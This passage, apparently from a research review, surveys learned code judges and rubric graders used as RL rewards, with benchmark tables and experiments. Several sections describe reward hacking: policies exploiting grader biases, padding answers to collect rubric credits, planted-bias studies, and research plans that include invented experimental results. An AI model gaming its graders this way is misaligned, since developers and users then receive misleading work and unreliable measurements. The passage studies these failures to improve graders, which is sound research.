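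Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, give an example of a bug that is easier to miss. A C++ function cleans up phone numbers by dropping every character that isn't a digit and then checking the length. An altered version converts the text to a number first but otherwise looks much the same. Both versions accept 2234567890. But the altered version stops reading 223-456-7890 at the first hyphen, so it is left with 223 and rejects a valid number. A reader who doesn't think of inputs with hyphens has no reason to reject the altered code.

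### Accuracy on pairs and on single answers

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems. In each pair, one answer passes all the tests and the other fails at least one. The judge has to pick the correct answer without running either, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy of five judges on pairs where both answers are complete programs.

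| Judge | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98.6% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5% | 78.1% | 47.8% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6% | 61.8% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 72.1% | 60.6% | 42.9% | 57.4% |

The top three judges reason at length before they answer. Qwen3-8B beats Self-Taught-70B, a judge almost nine times its size that Meta trained specifically for judging. Jiang and colleagues classed pairs as hard when few of the leading judges got them right. This selection lowers the scores on hard pairs, so scores below 50% there don't mean that the judges are worse than guessing in general.

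Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Deleting the comments from the code lowered average accuracy by only about one point. In the conference version of the benchmark, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also renamed variables and inserted misleading comments, and all the models were sensitive to such changes. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, also found that surface features unrelated to correctness affect judges' verdicts.

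GRPO needs a separate score for each output, and judges did much worse at this than at comparing pairs. When Jiang and colleagues asked judges to score one program at a time from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. Qwen3-14B gave the correct program the higher score in 45.5% of pairs and the wrong one in 7.6%, and tied on the rest. Counting ties as half gives 69%, not far below the 72.4% it reached side by side, so most of the drop came from ties rather than mistakes. The result for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is more worrying. It picked the correct program 67% of the time when it saw both, but when it scored them separately, it gave the wrong program the higher score more often than the correct one (31% against 21%). Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will work as a GRPO reward.

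### Which defects get past a judge

The phone-number function comes from AXIOMBench, a set of 1,962 programs that Wang and colleagues built by damaging good code according to 45 rules they wrote. Some rules only hurt readability, such as replacing descriptive names with single letters, and others damage the design, for instance by duplicating code. Others introduce bugs, from off-by-one errors to plausible but wrong algorithms. Tests showed whether each altered program still worked, and a programmer with 14 years' experience set the final score, from 0 for code that needs rewriting to 5 for code ready to use. The judges ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

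Wang and colleagues measured success with the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification:

| What the judge had to detect | Typical correlation |
|---|---|
| Code written for a different task | above 0.75 |
| Code that doesn't do what the task asks | 0.35 to 0.40 |
| Poor readability or design in working code | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Whether a repair would be large or small | below 0.10 |

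The judges nearly always spotted an irrelevant program, caught a fair share of functional bugs, and performed close to chance on maintainability. The result for functional bugs comes from a judge that only read the code. A judge that could also use tools, for example to run the program, did 17% better with DeepSeek and 21% better with Gemini.

On readability and design, simple measures of textual similarity to a reference program beat every judge, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.33. This result probably overstates how well the measures work, because the benchmark includes the reference programs as examples of top quality, and its poor programs are altered versions of good ones. A program's distance from the reference therefore partly reflects how much it was degraded.

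The judges were also too harsh. Excluding irrelevant programs, the true scores averaged 2.94 out of 5, while the judges' averages ranged from 1.39 to 2.36. For GRPO, the order in which judges rank programs matters more than uniform harshness, and the judges' rank correlation with the true scores was only 0.33 to 0.49.

### Newer judges and stronger agents

Most of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better on short programs. Farrag tested six small current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 1,036 short Python and Java programs whose labels had passed an audit. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones.

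Many of those rejections were right. Farrag rechecked the supposedly correct programs that at least one model had rejected, looking for inputs that made them fail, and found 39 further defective programs. Many were Java translations with faults such as integer overflow. In 29 of the 39 cases, a model had named the actual defect. After all the label corrections, the false-rejection rate fell to 3.7%. That figure is probably a little too low, since Farrag searched hardest among the programs that the models had rejected.

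Farrag repeated an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which found that judges reject a lot of correct code, and reject more of it when asked to explain the verdict and propose a fix. In the original experiment, that request raised false rejections from 41.9% to 60.7%. With the same programs and scoring, it raised them from 14.9% to 20.3% for Farrag's newer models. The prompt's effect is real but smaller than before, and some of the apparent false rejections are due to faulty labels. Farrag also showed the models what each program returned on the examples in the task description. This reduced false rejections by only 1.5 points and false acceptances by 0.5, so for programs this short the models did nearly as well by reading the code alone.

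The false-acceptance rate of 1% looks low enough for training, but it may be higher on a policy's own mistakes, which may be harder to see than the planted errors in short functions that make up most of this test. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) covers longer work, using patches that 35 coding agents wrote for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, with Gemini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol as judges. All three judges accepted more failed patches from agents that solved more issues overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. For failures on the same issue, the acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

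The same-issue comparison matters because stronger agents fail mostly on hard issues, where the judges were more lenient. Even on the same issues, stronger agents' failed patches were more convincing. This happened without any training against the judges. It supports one part of the gap view that Wang's small experiment couldn't test properly, namely that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as the models it grades improve. A developer who measures a judge's false-positive rate on an older model's patches will probably underestimate the rate for the next model.

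### How Pass@k hides damage

Coding evaluations often give a model several attempts at each problem and report Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The usual method is to generate n answers, count the c that succeed, and calculate

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The result is then averaged over all problems. If 1 answer out of 128 succeeds, Pass@1 for that problem is 0.8%, Pass@32 is 25% and Pass@128 is 100%.

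A high Pass@128 measured with reliable tests shows that the model can sometimes solve the problem, but one measured with a learned grader may reflect only the grader's occasional mistakes. If a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers at random, a model that never solves anything would still get at least one approval in 128 attempts on 92% of problems.

Fetanat's replay study compares the untrained Qwen model with the copies trained on tests and on the verdicts of the large judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. It uses 421 problems: the MBPP exercises and 164 from another set, HumanEval. Fetanat first saved 32 answers per problem from each model, then later used the saved copies to generate 128 more per problem, or 53,888 per model. The share of the judge-trained copy's answers that failed to parse was 0.42% in the first batch and 66.9% in the second.

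Nearly all of the broken answers had a stray closing bracket in otherwise plausible code, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. On 105 of the 421 problems, none of the 128 answers parsed, and all of them parsed on only 29 problems. The table shows how the judge and the tests scored this second batch.

| Scored by | Attempts (k) | Untrained model | Judge-trained copy | Gap in points, before rounding |
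|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1 | 84.1% | 68.1% | 16.0 |
| Judge | 32 | 96.1% | 94.0% | 2.1 |
| Judge | 128 | 97.2% | 96.4% | 0.7 |
| Tests | 1 | 33.7% | 11.4% | 22.3 |
| Tests | 32 | 42.9% | 24.7% | 18.1 |
| Tests | 128 | 44.2% | 28.3% | 15.9 |

On single attempts, the judge scored the broken model lower than the healthy one. With 128 attempts per problem, the gap shrinks to 0.7 points, and the 95% interval (−1.2 to 2.6) includes zero. The judge accepted 60.6% of the unparseable answers, and a problem needs only one approval to count as solved. About a third of the broken model's answers did parse, which also kept its score up, but if the judge had rejected all unparseable code, the score would have been 66.5% instead of 96.4%.

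The missing function names in the MBPP prompts lower every test score in the table, so the difference between 96.4% and 28.3% doesn't measure the judge's error. The change in the gaps is better evidence because all the models received the same prompts.

Fetanat's test with added brackets shows the same pattern, and here it is clear how the code was damaged. Adding a bracket to about 60% of the untrained model's answers lowered the judge's Pass@32 by 0.24 points. When almost all the answers had an added bracket, so that none could run, the judge's Pass@32 was still 91.9%.

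A smaller judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was given the same prompt and accepted 30.4% of the judge-trained copy's unparseable answers, half the larger judge's rate. It accepted 81.6% of the answers that parsed. Its Pass@32 for that copy was about 16 points lower in the second batch than in the first, compared with 3 points for the larger judge. Even so, its Pass@128 was 84.8%.

The cause of the damage is still unknown, and the study does not show that a policy gamed its judge. The test-trained copy could never have earned reward for a stray bracket, yet its answers broke in the same way. Fetanat found no checksums for the trained models' files, and nobody had recorded which tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) or chat template the first run used. This makes it impossible to confirm that both batches came from identical models. The untrained model, loaded from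 a public source, barely changed between batches (0.39% and 0.40% unparseable). The two damaged copies went through the same release process, so they are better counted as one incident.

### Five scorers on mathematics, two on code

In a companion study, Fetanat asked whether the choice of scorer changes how much a model seems to gain from training. For mathematics, Fetanat trained seven copies of the same Qwen model with various rewards and had each one answer 1,819 problems 32 times. Five scorers then marked the same answers. Three were programs that compared the final answer with a stored one, the first by exact text, the second within a numerical tolerance and the third by algebraic equality. The other two were the 72B and 7B judges.

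The five judges agreed closely. They put the untrained model's Pass@32 between 61% and 65%, and each trained copy's gain between 28 and 33 points. For any one copy, the largest and smallest estimates differed by at most 1.1 points. This is a good result for the judges, but they were given the reference answer, and checking whether two final answers match is much easier than checking whether two programs behave alike.

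On code, the untrained model already had a Pass@32 of 96.0% under the larger judge and 95.5% under the smaller one, so no gain could exceed about 4.5 points. The three copies trained on judges' verdicts gained between 0.24 and 1.43 points. Two of those copies differed only in their random seed. Both gained 0.71 points under the larger judge, but under the smaller one, one gained 0.48 and the other 1.43. The two judges also ranked the copies differently. Fetanat hadn't kept the verdicts for individual problems, so there is no way to tell whether any of these differences is more than chance. Fetanat also withheld the trained copies' test results after finding faults in the test software.

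Scores for single answers had more room to rise, but they also moved little. After 4,000 training steps, the larger judge accepted about 85.4% of answers to held-out problems from the copies trained on its verdicts, up from 84.0% before training. In Wang's experiments, acceptance often climbed above 90% within 150 steps. Fetanat's policies had a KL penalty and Wang's did not, which may partly explain the difference. Because the optimisation was so weak, Fetanat's results are little evidence of how reliable this judge would be under strong optimisation.

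Fetanat first attributed the large gap between the judge's scores and the tests' to over-generous judging, but later withdrew that explanation. For the untrained Qwen model and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the judge's scores were 52 to 54 points higher. Nearly all of that gap came from MBPP, where about 94% of Qwen's failures and 87% of Llama's occurred because the tests called a function name that didn't exist. Including the name in the prompt raised Llama's Pass@128 on MBPP from 16.7% to 81.7%, much as it had for Qwen. On HumanEval, where the prompt gives the name, the judge's scores were 5 to 9 points above the tests'. This gap is a more believable estimate of how much the judge overrates these models, but it is also based on Pass@k, so it is weak evidence about single answers.

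### Picking one of 32 patches and scoring all of them

A grader can choose well among finished patches and still give bad training rewards. In an invented example, an agent writes four patches for one issue. Patches 1 and 2 are correct, and patches 3 and 4 are wrong.

| | Patch 1 (correct) | Patch 2 (correct) | Patch 3 (wrong) | Patch 4 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A's score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
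| GRPO advantage | +1.15 | +0.82 | −0.82 | −1.15 |
| Grader B's score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GRPO advantage | +0.93 | −1.67 | +0.56 | +0.19 |

Both graders choose patch 1, so they look equally good in best-of-n selection. In training, grader B makes both wrong patches more likely and penalises a correct one most heavily. Its AUC on these four patches is 0.5, compared with 1 for grader A.

Shum and colleagues found that two graders had nearly equal best-of-32 gains, but one of them led training to collapse. As a possible explanation, they point out that 1 − AUC is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that a grader ranks in the wrong order, and that each such pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

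They also measured calibration, meaning how well a score matches the actual chance of success. If only 60% of the patches that score about 0.9 are correct, the grader is overconfident by 0.3 at that level. The expected calibration error sorts scores into ten bands and averages these gaps:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of patches in the band) × |average score − share correct|

The collapsing grader's calibration error was about three times the other's. Best-of-32 results can miss differences of this size completely. Shum and colleagues trained graders on the same amount of data with different proportions of successful and failed attempts, then tested them on patches by the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Max:

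| Successful : failed attempts | AUC | Calibration error | Issues solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The 1:4 grader was the best at picking patches. The 1:8 grader was almost as good at this as the 2:1 grader, but its calibration error was more than four times as large.

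It is less clear how much calibration itself matters in training. Shum and colleagues derive its effect for a simple algorithm that uses raw scores as rewards. But they trained with GSPO, which, like the related method GRPO, cancels any error that all the patches in a group share. Errors that differ within a group tend to put the patches in the wrong order as well. The two graders differed in AUC, calibration and training data, so the collapse can't be attributed specifically to AUC or to calibration.

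Shum and colleagues calculated the AUC figures over all 16,000 attempts at 500 issues together. A grader could therefore do fairly well just by recognising which issues are easy, since patches for easy issues are more often correct. That ability doesn't help under GRPO, which only compares patches for the same issue. The AUC within issues would be more relevant to training, and it may be lower.

Graders that read code without running it are also limited by how much text they can take in. An agent's full record on a software issue is often very long, and a grader with a 32,000-token limit could score only 12.5% of the records. Extending the limit to 256,000 tokens let it score all of them and raised the best-of-32 result from 67.4% to 74.4%.

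With enough training data and a long enough context limit, a grader that never runs code can provide a usable reward. Shum and colleagues trained one policy only on such a grader's scores and another only on test results. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of issues in several programming languages, the first solved 33.0% and the second 33.3%, while a policy trained on a poorly calibrated grader's scores solved 21.0%. The first two policies were also about level on three other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained on the better grader's scores initially improved faster than the test-trained one but did worse later in training. Shum and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate scores that no test had corrected.

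## Rubric graders and research plans

When a learned grader gives a research plan a single overall mark, the developer leaves the criteria and their weights to the grader. With a rubric, the developer sets both in advance.

### One criterion at a time

Some criteria describe things an answer should contain and carry positive weights. Others describe faults and carry negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, combine the marks like this, ignoring the minus signs when they add up the weights:

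score = (weight of good criteria met + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

Suppose a rubric for research plans gives 5 points for naming a baseline, 3 for stating how many times to repeat each experiment, and −2 for exceeding the computing budget. A plan that names a baseline, omits the number of repeats and stays within budget scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. A blank page scores 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 because it also stays within budget.

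Splitting a grade into separate criteria helps partly because each one is easier to judge. Checking whether a plan names a baseline takes much less judgement than deciding whether the plan is good. The criteria can also contain knowledge that the grader lacks, if a doctor or a paper's author supplied it. A score built from ten marks also leaves fewer ties within a GRPO group than a single pass-or-fail verdict.

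There is some evidence that training with rubrics works. According to *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026), the earlier paper *Rubrics as Rewards* reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training with a single overall rating. HealthBench is a medical benchmark scored with rubrics, so the larger gain may partly reflect practice at satisfying rubrics. The 7% gain is more convincing because GPQA-Diamond has science questions with known answers.

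A rubric score can be wrong because the grader credits an answer for a criterion it does not meet, or because the rubric has no criterion for something that matters. A more accurate grader fixes the first problem but not the second.

### Credit for criteria that were not met

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on open-ended questions, each with its own rubric. Separate runs covered 12,519 questions in medicine and 19,806 in science. In each field, they trained one copy of the model against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

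The reference grader was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were giving credit wrongly, which it did on 10% of all the criteria it graded in medicine and 20% in science.

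To see what the policy was learning, the researchers had it answer 300 held-out questions in each field every 25 training steps. They looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training grader marked as met now but had not marked as met 25 steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

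If the new credits have a total weight of 40 and the panel unanimously rejects credits with a total weight of 26, the exploitation rate is 65%. Credits on which the panel disagrees do not count as exploitation.

| Field | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
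| Science | gpt-oss-120b (strong) | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising almost to the end while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.379 at step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. The policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained against the strong grader reached 0.319 on HealthBench and stayed close to that score. The over-optimisation was fairly mild, since even the policy trained against the weak grader ended well above its starting point on both measures.

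The 65% figure is the share of new credits that are wrong, and the share among all credits may be quite different. A policy's answers also vary at random, so some criteria switch from unmet to met at every checkpoint without any learning. These switches make up a larger share of new credits as real improvement slows, which may explain part of the rise from 39% to 65%.

Mahmoud and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds, because all three panel models must reject a credit before it counts. That seems reasonable for the weak grader but is less clear for the strong one, gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did. In medicine, it scored 80.2 on a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. When the strong grader and the panel disagree, the panel may sometimes be wrong.

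The policy's size made little difference. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained in medicine against the weak grader, also started with a rate near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall. This counts somewhat against the view that how much a policy exploits a grader depends on how much more capable the grader is. All of these runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which did not prevent the exploitation.

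To find out what the graders were getting wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 wrong credits in one sentence, then grouped the explanations into three types. The last column gives invented answers that show how each type of failure might look for one criterion in the medical rubrics. That criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

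| Failure | Share of wrong credits | Answer that wrongly gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | Plasma volume grows more than red cell mass (no mention of dilution) |
| The grader credits something that the answer only implies | 34.6% | Mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy |
| The grader accepts a related claim or the right general topic | 29.4% | The heart pumps more blood in pregnancy |

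The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders, and those proportions barely changed during training. All three types favour an answer that touches on many points over one that states a few in full.

### Which biases a policy finds first

Ordinary graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses this reward:

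training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a tone marked by blessing phrases, a fixed layout, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with one planted bias at a time, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges. The policy learned to exploit the planted bias in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset.

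Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which two things had happened: the training reward had pulled away from the clean score, and the planted feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. They then went back to the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and measured how closely each feature went with good work:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers ÷ odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

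A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers.

| Tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

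Within each set of tasks, hacking began earlier for features that correlated more strongly with good answers. A plausible reason is that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, so it spreads before the bonus has much effect. But each set has only three cases, and a feature's initial frequency must matter too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features' rarity explains why hacking didn't occur in two settings, tone on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench.

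Once hacking had begun, its speed seemed to depend on how easily the policy could produce the feature. In five of the six settings, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The exception was layout. Qwen3-4B produced the required layout only 66% of the time when Wang and colleagues directly instructed it to, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. The size of the bonus made almost no difference to the speed.

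The damage varied a lot depending on the bonus. Training on the clean judge alone raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, but with a bonus for tone or particular words, it still ended slightly above 42.8.

A bonus of 0.5 is probably much larger than most natural biases, so these experiments are better evidence about the order in which a policy finds biases than about how soon it would find them in an ordinary run. The order is a problem for grading research plans because precise detail usually accompanies a good plan, so a grader's bias towards detail would be one of the first a policy finds.

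### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Because the strong grader in the Scale AI study made relatively few errors, the medical policy trained against it is a good test of the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel models compare this policy's answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric in hand, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy lost:

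| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubric weights explain much of this. Criteria that require an answer to include something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, had 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to being correct or leaving out something unwanted. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should include, but cannot list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and restraint fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

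The policy never sees the rubric, which probably contributes to over-optimisation. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria into the prompt, even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine, compared with 0.25 without them. (Their self-internalisation gap, a warning signal for over-optimisation, builds on the same contrast.) The model could already meet most criteria when it knew them. Much of what it learned in training may have been how to guess a rubric's contents, and an answer that mentions everything is more likely to cover them.

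The reversal may be somewhat smaller than it appears. When judging without a rubric, the judges were prompted to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none, which favours the untrained model's style. The longer answers did contain more false claims, but apparently because they contained more claims of every kind. For a given question, answers that met more content criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a larger share of false claims (a correlation of −0.01). On questions from HealthBench, the judges' overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

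With the rubrics unchanged, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training grader cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine, and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science.

### Rubrics that reward a wrong answer

A rubric can also contain a false criterion. This is a particular risk when a language model writes the rubrics. Developers often use one because experts are too slow and expensive for thousands of tasks. Qin and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well models write rubrics. It has 169 tasks in which the question requires a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem.

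One task is to give the probability, to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on prevention for an answer of 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant zero probability. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents gave no basis for a figure scored 36. The grader was following the rubric, so a more accurate grader would probably have given similar scores.

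In the test, a model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one. Claude Opus 5 then checks the designed answer against a certificate, which lists what an honest answer to that task must and must not claim. The attack succeeds if the designed answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

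Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. The attack succeeded against 8% of the rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the best of the eleven, and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. On 45 hard tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Those rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks on which at least two of three reference models had already failed. But no attack succeeded against rubrics written from the certificates for the same 45 tasks, so a sound rubric was possible for all of them. A crude rule that rewarded decisive answers failed on 64% of them, and seven of the eleven models did worse. Adding explicit safety guidance to the rubric writer's prompt did not solve the problem.

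The success rates depend heavily on the final check, which compares answers with the certificates. Qin and colleagues changed only the setup for this check, keeping one model's 45 rubrics, the attacks and the scores the same. The success rate was 33% with one setup, 76% with another and 67% with a third. All 15 attacks that succeeded under the strictest setup also succeeded under the other two. It is therefore fairly certain that models write exploitable rubrics, but much less certain how often they do.

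An attacker who reads the rubric also has an advantage over a policy in training. The policy has to discover a false criterion through its rewards, though it gets thousands of attempts.

### Training a model to write research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used machine-written rubrics to train models to plan research. They took the research goals from published papers, since a paper already contains a problem, its constraints and at least one solution.

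Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model, read each paper and picked out up to three new ideas. For each idea, it wrote a description of the problem the researchers had faced, 15 criteria that a good plan should meet, and a reference solution. Claude-4-Sonnet then cut the criteria to ten and selected the best of the three sets. This gave 6,872 training goals from machine learning papers, with separate collections from medicine and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

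One goal is to design a system that keeps improving the documentation of software tools, based on how well language models use those tools. Some of its criteria repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. Others come from the paper's own solution, including one that requires the system to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions of the documentation. A plan with a different but equally good stopping rule could lose that mark.

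The main policy was Qwen3-30B, and its grader was a frozen copy of the same model from before training. The policy sees only the goal, while the grader also gets the ten criteria and the reference solution. This difference is what makes self-grading workable, because checking a plan against ten known points is easier than thinking of them. The grader first lists the plan's weaknesses, which made it stricter. For each criterion, it then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines:

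- it covers everything in the criterion
- it is specific about how to do the work
- it has no overlooked flaws
- it justifies its choices
- it is efficient in cost and effort
- it raises no ethical problems
- it fits the rest of the plan

The criterion counts as met only if the grader finds no violation. The reward is then:

reward = criteria met ÷ total criteria − penalty

The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks the required markers around it, and 0 otherwise. A plan that is too long therefore cannot earn more than 0, however many criteria it meets. Goel and colleagues added the length limit because plans had grown much longer in their early runs. It keeps policies from raising their scores with ever longer answers, which was the easiest method the Scale AI policies used, but a policy can still pack more claims into the same number of words.

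Experiments on a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, suggest that the rubric's general guidelines and goal-specific criteria both help. With Claude-4-Sonnet as the judge, the policy met 12.0% of criteria before training and 29.7% after training with the full method. It met 20.9% when the grader had only the general guidelines and 19.8% when the grader had only the goal-specific criteria. Training the policy to imitate the reference solutions reduced the share to 3.4%. The policy copied their style, including the same opening word, but began to miss requirements that the goal stated explicitly.

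### Why training stopped at step 100

The 30B policy's self-grade rose throughout training. Scores from the reference grader, Claude-4-Sonnet, also rose at first but stopped rising with it after about step 120. Goel and colleagues therefore chose the checkpoint from step 100 as their main model.

On the guideline for specificity, both graders' scores rose until about step 140, after which only the self-grader's kept rising. On the guideline for cost and effort, the self-grader's scores rose while Claude's fell. Plans from steps 180 and 260 included numerical results from experiments that the model could not have run. Goel and colleagues suggest that the self-grader may have scored such figures as useful detail, which is the kind of early discovery that the CHERRL results would predict.

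The main runs left out the KL penalty, which is meant to limit over-optimisation. Leaving it out had helped in a test on the 4B policy with the 30B grader, where the policy met 29.7% of criteria without the penalty and 23.3% with it, again as graded by Claude-4-Sonnet. Goel and colleagues also read some of the outputs and saw no noticeable reward hacking. Plans from the policy trained without the penalty had more specific details and fewer unsupported claims.

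A likely explanation is that the starting model's plans were far from good ones. They met only 12% of criteria, so much of the change that a KL penalty would have discouraged was improvement. Over-optimisation was also less of a risk. The grader was larger than the policy and had the criteria and a reference solution, the word limit blocked the simplest exploit, and a reference grader determined when to stop. If a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found in 2022, it would have been largely redundant here.

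The penalty must have done more than slow the policy down, because the plans became less specific during training with it but not without it. A difference of 6.4 points is also surprisingly large for a coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in DeepSeekMath. Some of the difference may be luck, since the published error bars come from resampling the test results and don't capture variation between training runs.

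The Scale AI policies still exploited their weak grader, even with a KL coefficient ten times as large. A KL penalty therefore doesn't make up for an inaccurate grader, and a developer with a good grader and a separate way to decide when to stop training may do better without the penalty. A developer with neither has less reason to omit it.

### What the experts preferred

Goel and colleagues used human experts only once, at the end. They recruited 25 people with machine learning expertise, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans by the untrained model and the model at training step 100 for 100 research goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes per assessment, or 225 hours in total. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of assessments. All three preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the untrained model's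 plan on 2.

| Question | Experts preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The experts' ratings are good evidence that rubric training can improve research plans, and much better evidence than another model's score would be. The improvement was modest, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts judged the plans only by reading them, since nobody carried them out.

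The low figure for feasibility probably comes from how the rubric works. Cost was one of the seven guidelines, but the grader checked it separately for each criterion, and ten additions can each look small while adding up to more than a student could finish. Model judges compared a 4B policy trained with the full rubric against one trained with only the general guidelines, and the results fit this explanation. The full-rubric policy won 85.3% of comparisons on soundness but only 16.2% on feasibility.

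The experts also rated the rubrics and judged 84% of the criteria at least necessary for a good plan. This is reassuring about the criteria that were included, but it doesn't show which ones are missing.

Goel and colleagues also checked how well model judges could stand in for the experts. They used Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

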